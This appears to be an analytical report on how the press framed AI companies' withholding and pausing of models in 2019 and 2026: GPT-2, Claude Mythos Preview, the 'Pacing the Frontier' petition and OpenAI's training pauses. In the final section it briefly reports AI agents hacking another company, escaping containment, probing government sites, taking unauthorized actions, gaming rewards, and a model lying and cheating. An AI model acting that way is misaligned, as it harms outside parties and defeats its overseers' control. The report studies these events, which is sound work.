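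Other objections had less to do with publicity. Anima Anandkumar, a professor at the California Institute of Technology who also worked for the chipmaker Nvidia, told James Vincent that any determined and well-funded group could rebuild GPT-2, including a state that wanted propaganda. Delip Rao, an expert on text generation, argued that people who spread fake news mostly copy and paste, so better writing would not help them much. If they were right, withholding the model was futile or unnecessary, but that does not show that OpenAI did it for attention, because people often take useless precautions sincerely.

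Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, replied that it was "important to distinguish what we said from what others said". He conceded that the company should have distinguished GPT-2's abilities more clearly from the risks of future systems. OpenAI had told journalists about the model's faults and hoped they would notice them when they tried it, but this happened less than he expected. He also pointed out that the company could release a model later but could never take one back. Some outsiders agreed with the decision. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, argued that considering misuse before release was the only sustainable path for AI research.

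### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Seven years later, Anthropic gave its reasons in much more detail. *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model. It also promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software.

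The announcement described three examples of flaws that the model had found and software maintainers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. For flaws that nobody had yet fixed, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, short codes that reveal nothing about the flaws but allow the company to prove later what it knew in April.

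To attack a system through a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. In Anthropic's tests on flaws in the Firefox browser, the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview produced 181, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*.

OpenAI described its approach to GPT-2 as "responsible disclosure", a computer security term for telling a manufacturer about a flaw privately and publishing the details after a reasonable time. In one of the better criticisms of the decision, the digital rights group EFF objected that no manufacturer could repair society's vulnerability to fake news and that OpenAI had set no date for publishing. In 2026, by contrast, Anthropic had manufacturers to tell about the flaws Claude Mythos Preview found. OpenBSD's developers could fix the flaw in their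 software, and anyone who doubted Anthropic could inspect the repair. Outsiders had much less evidence in February 2019, when, as VentureBeat reported, they could not fully verify GPT-2's results.

### How outlets told the Mythos story

Business coverage took the danger seriously and paid close attention to who had access. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026), an opinion piece for Forbes, called the model a consequential breakthrough, but "invite-only" in the headline makes the programme sound like an exclusive club. Fortune (2026) described a possible wave of attacks on banks, power grids and hospitals, and presented the limited release as Anthropic's attempt to prevent it. It then reported that some researchers doubted how much Mythos added, because smaller, openly available models could perhaps do much of the same work. Fortune observed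 that this was not reassuring. If the doubters are right, Anthropic exaggerated how special Mythos was, but the public is in more danger than the announcement implied, since nobody can restrict a model that is already free to download.

General and technology outlets gave more space to Anthropic's motives. The Agile Brand Guide's *Anthropic Mythos controversy*, a marketing publication's summary of the coverage, says the Associated Press reported suspicions that Anthropic's warning was partly a marketing tactic. It also says Wired found that some researchers saw a real turning point, while others saw hype that made Mythos look "uniquely powerful and exclusive".

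Reports on the first outside tests show how much emphasis matters. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, called the model "a step up" over earlier ones and found significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Quinn, writing for the technology news site DIGIT, called the model "much-hyped" and led with the institute's inability to establish whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems, reporting the improvement lower down. Neither account is inaccurate, but a reader of Quinn's opening would think the tests had weakened Anthropic's case.

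Several writers brought up GPT-2 and drew opposite lessons from it. The Decoder contrasted it with Mythos, arguing that "this time there's real evidence on the table". A newsletter article on DeepLearning.AI, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, compared Anthropic's caution with OpenAI's release strategy and concluded that the caution might be justified but had "elements of a publicity stunt". The Decoder also opened by stating that OpenAI had "declared" GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", putting the headline writers' phrase in quotation marks as if it were the company's own. Readers who remember the episode that way will mistake OpenAI's hesitant claim for a bold one that turned out to be wrong.

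The programmer Simon Willison judged the restriction prudent in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). The Decoder quotes him as saying that calling a model too dangerous is "a great way to build buzz", but that he expected the caution to be warranted here. A reader who commented on 17 April under *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier, 2026), a post on a well-known security blog, was less trusting. The reader saw no flood of fixes for critical flaws and dismissed everything beyond a modest improvement as "marketing FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt).

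### What would count for and against the marketing frame

The accusation usually combines two claims. One is that the company exaggerated the danger, which outsiders can test. The other is that it restricted the model in order to get attention, which they can only infer. Three kinds of evidence bear on them:

| Evidence | Supports the marketing frame if | Counts against it if |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Testers find nothing beyond what earlier models could do | Testers confirm a large jump in the dangerous ability |
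| Commercial cost | The company loses few sales or gains more than it loses | The company gives up substantial revenue |
| Later release | It releases the same thing with no new reason or safeguard | It releases a safer version, or the risk has fallen |

**Outside checks.** The most thorough public review is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published on 11 June 2026 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview appeared about seven months earlier than expected from the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend (1 to 5 months).

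Some sceptics had argued that GPT-5.5 was just as good as Mythos and had caused no catastrophe. Epoch found that they had often relied on tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Both models also scored near the maximum on several older benchmarks, so those tests could not show which was better. In one of the British institute's harder exercises, an attack on a simulated network, the April version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and every other model failed all 10.

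The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Epoch counted the high-severity and critical flaws recorded for 21 organisations and found that the total exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and by 262% in May. The increase that the commenter on Schneier's blog had looked for had therefore arrived, or at least begun. But Project Glasswing also paid for an enormous search, so the increase may not be due to the new model's abilities. Earlier models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

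There are signs that other models could have found the flaws that Anthropic showcased for Mythos Preview. The security company AISLE reported that some small open models recognised several of them. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* noted that Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 unknown flaws, in almost the same words it later used for Mythos. The developers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. But this was an unusually hard test, because those tools had left little to find. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was probably better at finding flaws mainly because it raised fewer false alarms and judged more accurately which flaws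 were serious.

Anthropic had claimed a leap in both finding flaws and building exploits. The review confirms the leap in building exploits, where Mythos improved most, but leaves the claim about finding flaws open. The confirmed leap may matter more for the decision to restrict the model. If earlier models could already find flaws cheaply, the difficulty of building exploits was one of the main things still holding attackers back. Epoch concluded that these abilities "aren't just 'hype'" and that wide access would force companies to repair flaws much faster. Some of its evidence came from Anthropic and from partners given free access, but the British institute's results did not.

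GPT-2 does less well on this test. It wrote better than earlier models, but Vincent reported that even OpenAI agreed it was not a breakthrough as such, and nobody showed that it made disinformation more effective in practice.

**Commercial cost.** Withholding GPT-2 cost OpenAI little revenue, because it would otherwise have given the model away. Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview, but not all sales. On the day of the announcement, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) advertised it to approved customers as "Anthropic's most advanced AI model to date". The $100 million in credits covered usage of Anthropic's own product, which presumably cost the company less to supply than its customers would have paid. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output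 tokens.

Anthropic may also have gained indirectly. Trent (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos*, argued that "the model you cannot have" makes people want the company's other products more. According to the DeepLearning.AI newsletter, Anthropic had little to lose as long as its model was ahead of competitors'. Nobody has published an estimate of how the restriction affected sales, so the most that can be said is that Anthropic could afford it. That makes it weaker evidence of sincerity than an expensive sacrifice would be, but companies should take cheap precautions too.

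On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, treated this as proof of a trick. He wrote that Anthropic had "played the media like a fiddle", seen its valuation jump, and then added some guardrails and put the model on sale, a pattern he called "scare, hype, release". He also noted that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who went on to found Anthropic with others, had co-written OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement.

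Anthropic's reversal was less sharp than Marcus suggested, because the version it sold to the public in June differed from the one it had withheld in April. It had also said in April that it eventually wanted to offer models of this class widely, after trying out new safeguards on a less capable one. The public version, Claude Fable 5, passed high-risk requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, while trusted partners could use Mythos 5 with some of those safeguards removed, according to mythos.one, an unofficial site about the model. In October Anthropic was still vetting security professionals before giving them versions with fewer blocks.

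The speed of the release is harder to defend. Anthropic had warned that protecting the world's software "might take years", and nine weeks is too short to fix thousands of flaws and get everyone to install the fixes. The release was prudent only if the safeguards worked, and customers had no good way to judge whether they did. If hackers could easily bypass them, Marcus would have a strong case that the danger had not fallen. That would be evidence that Anthropic was reckless in June, but it would not necessarily show that its caution in April was a pretence.

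Marcus himself had been more divided at first. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he insisted that AI could cause harm without being generally intelligent. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, he felt "to a certain degree" that Anthropic had played the public, but still took the model as proof that regulators needed to prepare. On the other side, Wiblin, whose own outlet had published an alarming video, put the odds that he and others had exaggerated Mythos' cyber capabilities at about even in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, thought that Mythos roughly fitted the trend given its larger size, but that Glasswing was still necessary because hacking ability had crossed a dangerous threshold.

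### Sincere caution can also be good publicity

Warning that a model is dangerous also promotes it as powerful. Shevlane explains that researchers saw OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 mainly as a boast because they were already annoyed that corporate laboratories took too much credit for gradual, shared progress. The warning alone doesn't show whether OpenAI wanted to caution people or promote the model.

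His interviews are the best evidence about motive in either case, though the employees were describing their own conduct in hindsight. The senior employee, whom he calls Cameron, recalled colleagues saying "don't release this before the midterms", meaning the American elections of November 2018. That was months before any journalist had heard of GPT-2. Cameron said that OpenAI withheld the model both because of possible misuse and as "a symbolic thing", to get researchers used to holding some work back before the stakes rose. When staff saw that Google was working on similar systems, they wanted to speak first, and Cameron remembered thinking, "We should try and frame this."

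The critics were right that OpenAI wanted attention and tried to shape the story. They were probably wrong to assume that this ruled out a concern for safety, because OpenAI could not change how a whole field publishes without getting the field's attention. Cameron also said the staff had expected the reaction to be "awful", which would be unusual for a publicity stunt, at least one aimed at other researchers. Project Glasswing also needed attention, because Anthropic wanted software companies to prepare, governments to help and other AI developers to join.

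Attention can also undermine a restriction by encouraging others to rebuild the withheld model. Connor Leahy, a German undergraduate, spent about 200 hours trying to rebuild GPT-2, partly because OpenAI had made it seem forbidden. "It was much cooler to do something scary," he told Shevlane. He decided not to publish his version only after a safety researcher persuaded him that it would set a bad example. According to Cameron, Nvidia trained a larger model that summer and kept it private to avoid bad press after OpenAI's warnings. If that is true, the GPT-2 coverage led Nvidia to withhold a model for reasons of publicity alone.

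The shared authorship that Marcus pointed out is also consistent with both explanations. The same people might have withheld Mythos because they learned in 2019 that fear works as marketing, or because they had believed since then that some models should not be public. To tell which explanation is right, outsiders would need internal documents from before the announcement, such as a record of whether executives first discussed the test results or the expected coverage. No such record is public for Mythos.

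Later events are poor evidence for judging the decision. Marcus opened his June post by remarking that the world had not ended. That would also be true if Mythos Preview was dangerous and its partners repaired the worst flaws in time, so the absence of disaster does not distinguish a needless precaution from a successful one. A wave of attacks after June would show that the danger was real, but not that Anthropic had acted because of it.

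GPT-2 offers a slightly better test, because people were still watching for misuse when OpenAI's restriction stopped working. From August 2019 anyone could download a model of roughly similar quality, so the restriction could no longer explain why so little misuse had come to light. This suggests that GPT-2 was not very dangerous, but the evidence is weak because only about ten weeks passed between the Brown students' release and OpenAI's November report, and machine-written propaganda is hard to detect. Nor does it show whether OpenAI's staff were sincere, which depends on what they believed in February 2019.

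## The 2026 requests for a means to slow AI development

Anthropic could withhold Mythos Preview by itself, but no single company can slow the whole industry. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and then more than a thousand employees of competing AI companies argued that the world needed a way to slow it. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, though some news outlets reported in headlines that they had. Outsiders can seldom test a company's claims about an unreleased model, but anyone could read these requests and check whether reporters had described them correctly.

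### What Anthropic and the signers asked for

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, is mostly about how much of the company's work AI now does. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic cautioned that this overstated the gain in productivity. If these trends continue, an AI system might one day design and build its own successor, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic feared this could make it harder for people to stay in control.

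Near the end of the piece, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". They argued that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Somebody would also have to decide what triggers the pause, what ends it and who judges. Verification would be difficult because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo. A company that cheated might take the lead. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if such a system existed and its competitors verifiably did the same.

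OpenAI had argued a day earlier that no one company should decide the pace of AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The following week, OpenAI's leaders proposed an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' statement of 28 July, is about 150 words long. The signers warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people could understand or control it. They asked only that Washington back international work on the technical and political tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, wrote in a comment beside her signature that building this capacity "is not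 the same as deciding when, or whether, to use it".

By that evening 1,134 people had signed, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to a copy of the list posted by akrolsmir (2026). The total later reached 1,386. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. Sam Altman did not sign it, but he told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language.

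A small minority of the companies' employees signed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quotes a rough count based on LinkedIn profiles that put the signers at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. A much larger share of senior researchers signed.

### How the headlines described the request

The Next Web described the request accurately in its headline, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Notebookcheck's headline, *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, is inaccurate because it omits "for a way", which turns a request for a means to slow AI into a request to slow it.

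The table classifies 16 headlines from the days after the statement appeared, and the first description of the request in the text of 12 reports. A description is accurate if readers would learn that the signers wanted tools or some other preparation, wrong if readers would think they asked for the slowdown itself, and ambiguous if it could be read either way.

CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) is wrong in its headline and first sentence, which says the signers urged the government "to slow the pace" of development, but its second sentence correctly mentions tools. AFP's *AI leaders call for industry slowdown after security scare* opens with a request to slow the *release* of advanced models, not their development. The headline of The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) is also wrong, but this podcast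 newsletter later calls the request "narrow" and describes it correctly.

SiliconANGLE's headline, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), is accurate, but the article's first sentence mentions only a new approach to regulation. Reuters' *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* is vague about the request's purpose, but nobody would take it for a call to slow down. A Reuters report the same day opened with "tools for managing the pace".

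Several headlines are harder to judge. Nolan's (2026) Fortune article, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described them as seeking help with "an AI slowdown plan", which could be a plan for an emergency or for next month. Her first sentence clarifies this by adding "if it ever becomes necessary". DPA's *Over 1,000 AI workers urge safeguards to slow AI development* (2026) and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also have ambiguous headlines above accurate descriptions. So does GigaLaw's *OpenAI, Anthropic Ask U.S. Government to 'Deliberately Pace' AI Development*, which reproduces the opening of a Washington Post story. Le360's headline, *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026), is nearly the same. Semafor described the petition as "calling for regulation",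 which might mean rules that slow AI now or the means to do so later.

| Code | Headlines | First description in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4: NBC News, Reuters, SiliconANGLE, The Next Web | 7: Axios, DPA, GigaLaw, Nolan, Notebookcheck, Reuters, The Next Web |
| Ambiguous | 8: Axios, Bloomberg, DPA, GigaLaw, Le360, Nolan, Politico, The Information | 3: Semafor, SiliconANGLE, The AI Daily Brief |
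| Wrong | 4: AFP, CNN, Notebookcheck, The AI Daily Brief | 2: AFP, CNN |

Eleven reports appear in both columns. The text was more accurate than the headline in six and less accurate in one, so shortening probably caused much of the inaccuracy in the headlines. These are one reader's judgements on a handful of English-language reports, so they can't be used to estimate how often the press got the request wrong. The same story can also appear under different headlines. Criminal Law Library Blog's *Pacing the Frontier* lists the Washington Post story under a different headline, in which the companies ask the government to "consider slowing down AI".

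The counts depend heavily on what "pace" means. Five of the eight ambiguous headlines describe the signers as asking the government to pace AI, or to help pace it, without mentioning tools. The AI Daily Brief lists Bloomberg's as "More Than 1,100 AI Workers Call for US to Pace Tech Growth". A coder who read "pace" as a polite word for "slow" would mark all five wrong, bringing the total to nine wrong headlines out of 16.

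Headlines saying that staff called for a slowdown are partly defensible, because some signers wanted one, although the statement they all signed did not request it. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race," and Axios and The Next Web quoted him. His colleague David Clyde was afraid of every path without "a near-future negotiated slowdown". But Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and signed to have the option of slowing down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

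Coverage of Anthropic's June statement had been no more accurate. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) presented an option as a demand. So did the headline of Nolan's *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026), in which the company "urges a global pause". Arab News' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026), which used a Reuters report, kept the condition "if risks rise". Quartz (2026) correctly described a request for a "coordinated mechanism". Fortune and SiliconANGLE both kept closer to the text in July, perhaps because that month's statement did not contain the word "pause".

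### A problem no company can solve alone

The signers themselves wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally, and Axios called the situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma". In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had both stopped. Axios's description combines the prudence frame, which treats the danger as real, with the race frame, which explains the companies' behaviour by what each would lose by falling behind.

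The Next Web quoted the bluntest objection, from former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky: "It is their company. They could just stop." Anthropic had already answered this in June, saying that one laboratory could pause immediately but that this would mostly change who was ahead. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Vie McCoy of OpenAI similarly praised the letter for asking the government to do something the companies could not do on their own. Some signers also mentioned antitrust law, which can make it risky for competitors to agree to slow down.

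Sinofsky's objection is stronger against the headlines than against the statement. The signers wanted a means of slowing everyone later, which no company can create by stopping its own work. If they had wanted AI slowed at once, it would be fair to ask why they did not start with their own work. A weaker version of the objection still holds, because companies can take some steps alone. OpenAI had just paused some training after its agents hacked another company. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed but wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms "even before the USG gets involved". The AI Daily Brief complained that such senior signers could have proposed a date or a first draft of the criteria.

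The economist Christian Catalini asked, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" The signers address this by including the word "international" in their request. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Neither country has much reason to wait unless it can confirm that the other is waiting, so this answer depends on verification tools that do not yet exist. The politics may be no easier. By September, China had called the idea a "Cold War tactic", and TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* was asking experts why.

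### Regulation that shuts out competitors

Regulatory capture happens when rules meant to protect the public end up serving the companies they govern. The suspicion that AI companies want this is older than the petition. In 2023, The Economist suggested that strict rules might protect the companies with an early lead. In July 2026, according to The AI Daily Brief's summary of his post, the policy analyst Adam Thierer called it outrageous that the two leading laboratories wanted the government to seek limits on the entire sector. The Next Web reported the accusation but called it "a charge, not a proven motive".

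The strongest argument that the request serves large AI companies holds even if everyone behind it is sincere. Governments know less about frontier models than the companies that build them, so those companies would probably help design the tools for slowing development, just as OpenAI helped word the request. If the tools turned into licences or expensive audits, a large company could afford them more easily than a start-up. The timing added to the suspicion of self-interest. An opinion piece on Singapore Law Watch noted that Anthropic made its June appeal while seeking a valuation of $1 trillion. In July, days before the petition, Anthropic also did not sign an open letter defending models that anyone can download, though Willison quotes its reply that it "has never advocated for a ban" on them.

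O'Callahan (2026), a Google employee and signatory, wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that he signed because "I agree with the statement" and that he believed everyone he knew on the list was sincere. He suspected that people looked for ulterior motives partly out of fear, since it would be disturbing if the signers meant what they wrote. This is a good reply to an accusation of bad faith, but a sincere engineer can still support a rule that happens to protect his employer.

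The wording of the request provides a better defence against the charge of capture. A limit on the frontier would first hold back the leading companies, including those where most of the signers work, and give smaller competitors time to catch up. Capture usually protects leading companies from smaller competitors. But a fixed limit could also stop a newcomer from overtaking the leaders. Nobody can tell which effect would be stronger because, as the Center for American Progress observed, the letter left the mechanisms undefined.

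Some signers shared the critics' worry. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "conflicted" because he was "firmly opposed to regulatory capture". Luke Drago of Thinking Machines thought that many proposals for a pause would concentrate power, but he signed because he thought a mechanism invented during a crisis was likely to be bad. According to AFP, Altman told an interviewer that any slowdown would have to avoid feeling like regulatory capture or "collusion among the frontier labs".

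This charge fits none of the five working frames. Like the marketing frame, it attributes a commercial motive to the companies, but the advantage would come from the law rather than from publicity.

### Needless gloom

On the day the petition appeared, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, complained that discussion of AI was full of "doom". He argued in The Wall Street Journal that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, should not be "restricted to a few institutions". According to The Next Web, he also told The New York Times that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values".

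Zuckerberg argues that if a few companies or governments hold the strongest models, everyone else has to trust them, and defenders may lack tools as good as the attackers'. An event that month gave him some support. According to The AI Daily Brief, an openly available Chinese model had helped the AI company Hugging Face fend off OpenAI's escaped agents. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) summed up the wider dispute as whether safety comes from "spreading powerful AI or containing it".

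Semafor presented Zuckerberg as disagreeing with the petition, but the remarks it quotes are about who should have access to AI, not how fast it should advance. Someone could consistently want many people to have access to powerful models and also want a way to slow the next generation. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the petition, writing that society "might not be ready" for the rate of progress. Meta declined to comment to CNN.

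The charge of gloom fits Gao's comment better than it fits the statement, which begins with the "dramatically better future" that AI could help create. Nate Soares, who thinks advanced AI could well wipe out humanity, criticized the statement as too cheerful. He objected in particular to "To realize AI's potential", because it implies that AI is basically good and needs only some extra care. The most direct reply to Zuckerberg came from Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, who wrote that good outcomes were the most likely but that the chance of a catastrophe was "high enough to be worth taking seriously".

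### Why "pacing" replaced "pause"

The word "pause" was already associated with a widely publicised open letter that had called for one in 2023. When Anthropic used the word in June 2026, the Internet Governance Project (2026), a group of academic critics, treated the company's statement as an attempt to revive that campaign. Ball felt the need to explain that the July petition was not "Pause AI 2.0".

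Mowshowitz considers the word "pacing" one of the petition's cleverest choices, because people could sign without believing that the time to slow down had come or ever would. McCoy signed while writing, "I'm not in favor of stopping." Soares called "pace" a weasel-word because it lets people who want very different things sign the same sentence. Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta, signed but wanted "much more clarity" about what the phrase meant. Mowshowitz was not one of the organisers, so he can explain the word's effect but not necessarily why they chose it.

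Reporters also dropped "pause", at least from their headlines. None of the 16 headlines used it, while six used "pace", three of them in quotation marks, and nine used "slow" or "slowdown". Few writers openly questioned the new word, though Nolan called the letter "notably careful and slightly vague", and Axios described "pacing" as anodyne in August. Most either repeated it or reworded it, and both practices continued into September. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) kept "deliberately pace" in quotation marks, while Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) used "slow" instead.

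Translating "pace" as "slow" soon became easier to defend, because the companies changed how they used the word. In July they used it for something the world might need to do later. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of their models. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

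By the end of November he had gone further, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" to stop or pause AI development, though his company had included a temporary pause among the options it wanted the world to have. Lifland (2026) quoted and disagreed with that sentence in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

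## OpenAI's training pauses and withheld model, August to November 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their own work while companies and critics argued about how the whole industry might slow down. Between August and November 2026, OpenAI delayed one model, paused some training twice and decided not to release another model. Anthropic also paused some of its training. Many outlets covered these decisions within a day or two, so their stories are convenient for trying out the five frame tests.

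### What the companies announced

In each case the company cited tests or incidents in which its models had shown dangerous skills or gone beyond their instructions.

- **7 August.** OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, its next model, and paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Under its Preparedness Framework, a set of internal safety rules, a model counts as critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Altman wrote that OpenAI needed "a little longer", but "hopefully not too long", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026).
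- **18 August.** OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Its largest planned run stayed on hold, with no restart date, while smaller ones continued. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* stressed that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".
- **31 August.** Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had stopped reinforcement learning in its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, along with some hacking tests. Most of this work had resumed.
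- **3 September.** OpenAI released the delayed model as GPT-6 Astra. Its president ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as reported in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).
- **12 September.** Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and Altman agreed.
- **25–26 September.** OpenAI announced a second training pause. It would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it expected to pause again in future, reported Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.
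- **28 September.** OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had been expected to launch in October.
- **Mid-November.** OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

All the pauses were partial, and some reports got their timing or scope wrong. ABC News wrote on 18 August that OpenAI "would pause" some training, but OpenAI was describing two weeks that had already passed. Help Net Security's headline, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, was more precise because it named the part of the work that was still stopped. After Anthropic's disclosure, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company was now moving about 150 engineers to security work, although Anthropic had described the transfer as part of an effort that began in April and was mostly complete by early summer. Nolan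 (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, gave the right month.

Headlines often linked a pause to an incident with "after" or "following", which can lead readers to assume that the incident caused the pause. Fortune used "following Hugging Face hack" in August. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but the headline was fair because OpenAI's announcement listed that incident first of the two developments behind its decision.

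The Associated Press headline on the second pause is more doubtful. It linked the pause to agents probing government websites, and Condon wrote that the decision came "just hours after" OpenAI disclosed those incidents. But according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, OpenAI's incident report linked the pause to a separate escape on 20 September. If TechSpot is right, Condon had the order of events right, but many readers would have inferred the wrong cause.

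Reporters can only frame the decisions they hear about. Anthropic's August post also described earlier slowdowns. In February the company had thrown away three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was gaming its rewards, and in April it had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month.

### Seven verbs for one decision

Ray (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Within a day, headline writers had used at least seven verbs for the decision: delays, holds off, shelves, pulls, drops, cancels and scraps.

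The word "delays" in NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) leads readers to expect OpenAI to release the model later. Hale's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (2026) creates the same expectation with a summary line predicting that GPT-6.1 "likely faces delays". "Pulls" in Hale's headline is also a little misleading, since it can suggest that OpenAI withdrew a model people were already using.

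"Holds off", in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, left a later release possible without promising one, and so did Ray's "shelves". The other verbs, "drops", "cancels" and "scraps", sound final. Gizchina used "drops" in *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026). "Cancels" appeared in Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) and Moon's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (2026), and "scraps" in Sunil's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (2026).

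According to CBS News, OpenAI said it had chosen not to release the model. "Cancels the release" describes that decision best. "Delays" implies a promise to release it later, while Gangwar's "cancels GPT-6.1 Astra" could mean that OpenAI had abandoned the model. "Shelves" is also accurate, because OpenAI is keeping the model but not releasing it. Some outlets were inconsistent within a single story. Gizchina, for example, used "drops" in its headline and "delayed" in its summary.

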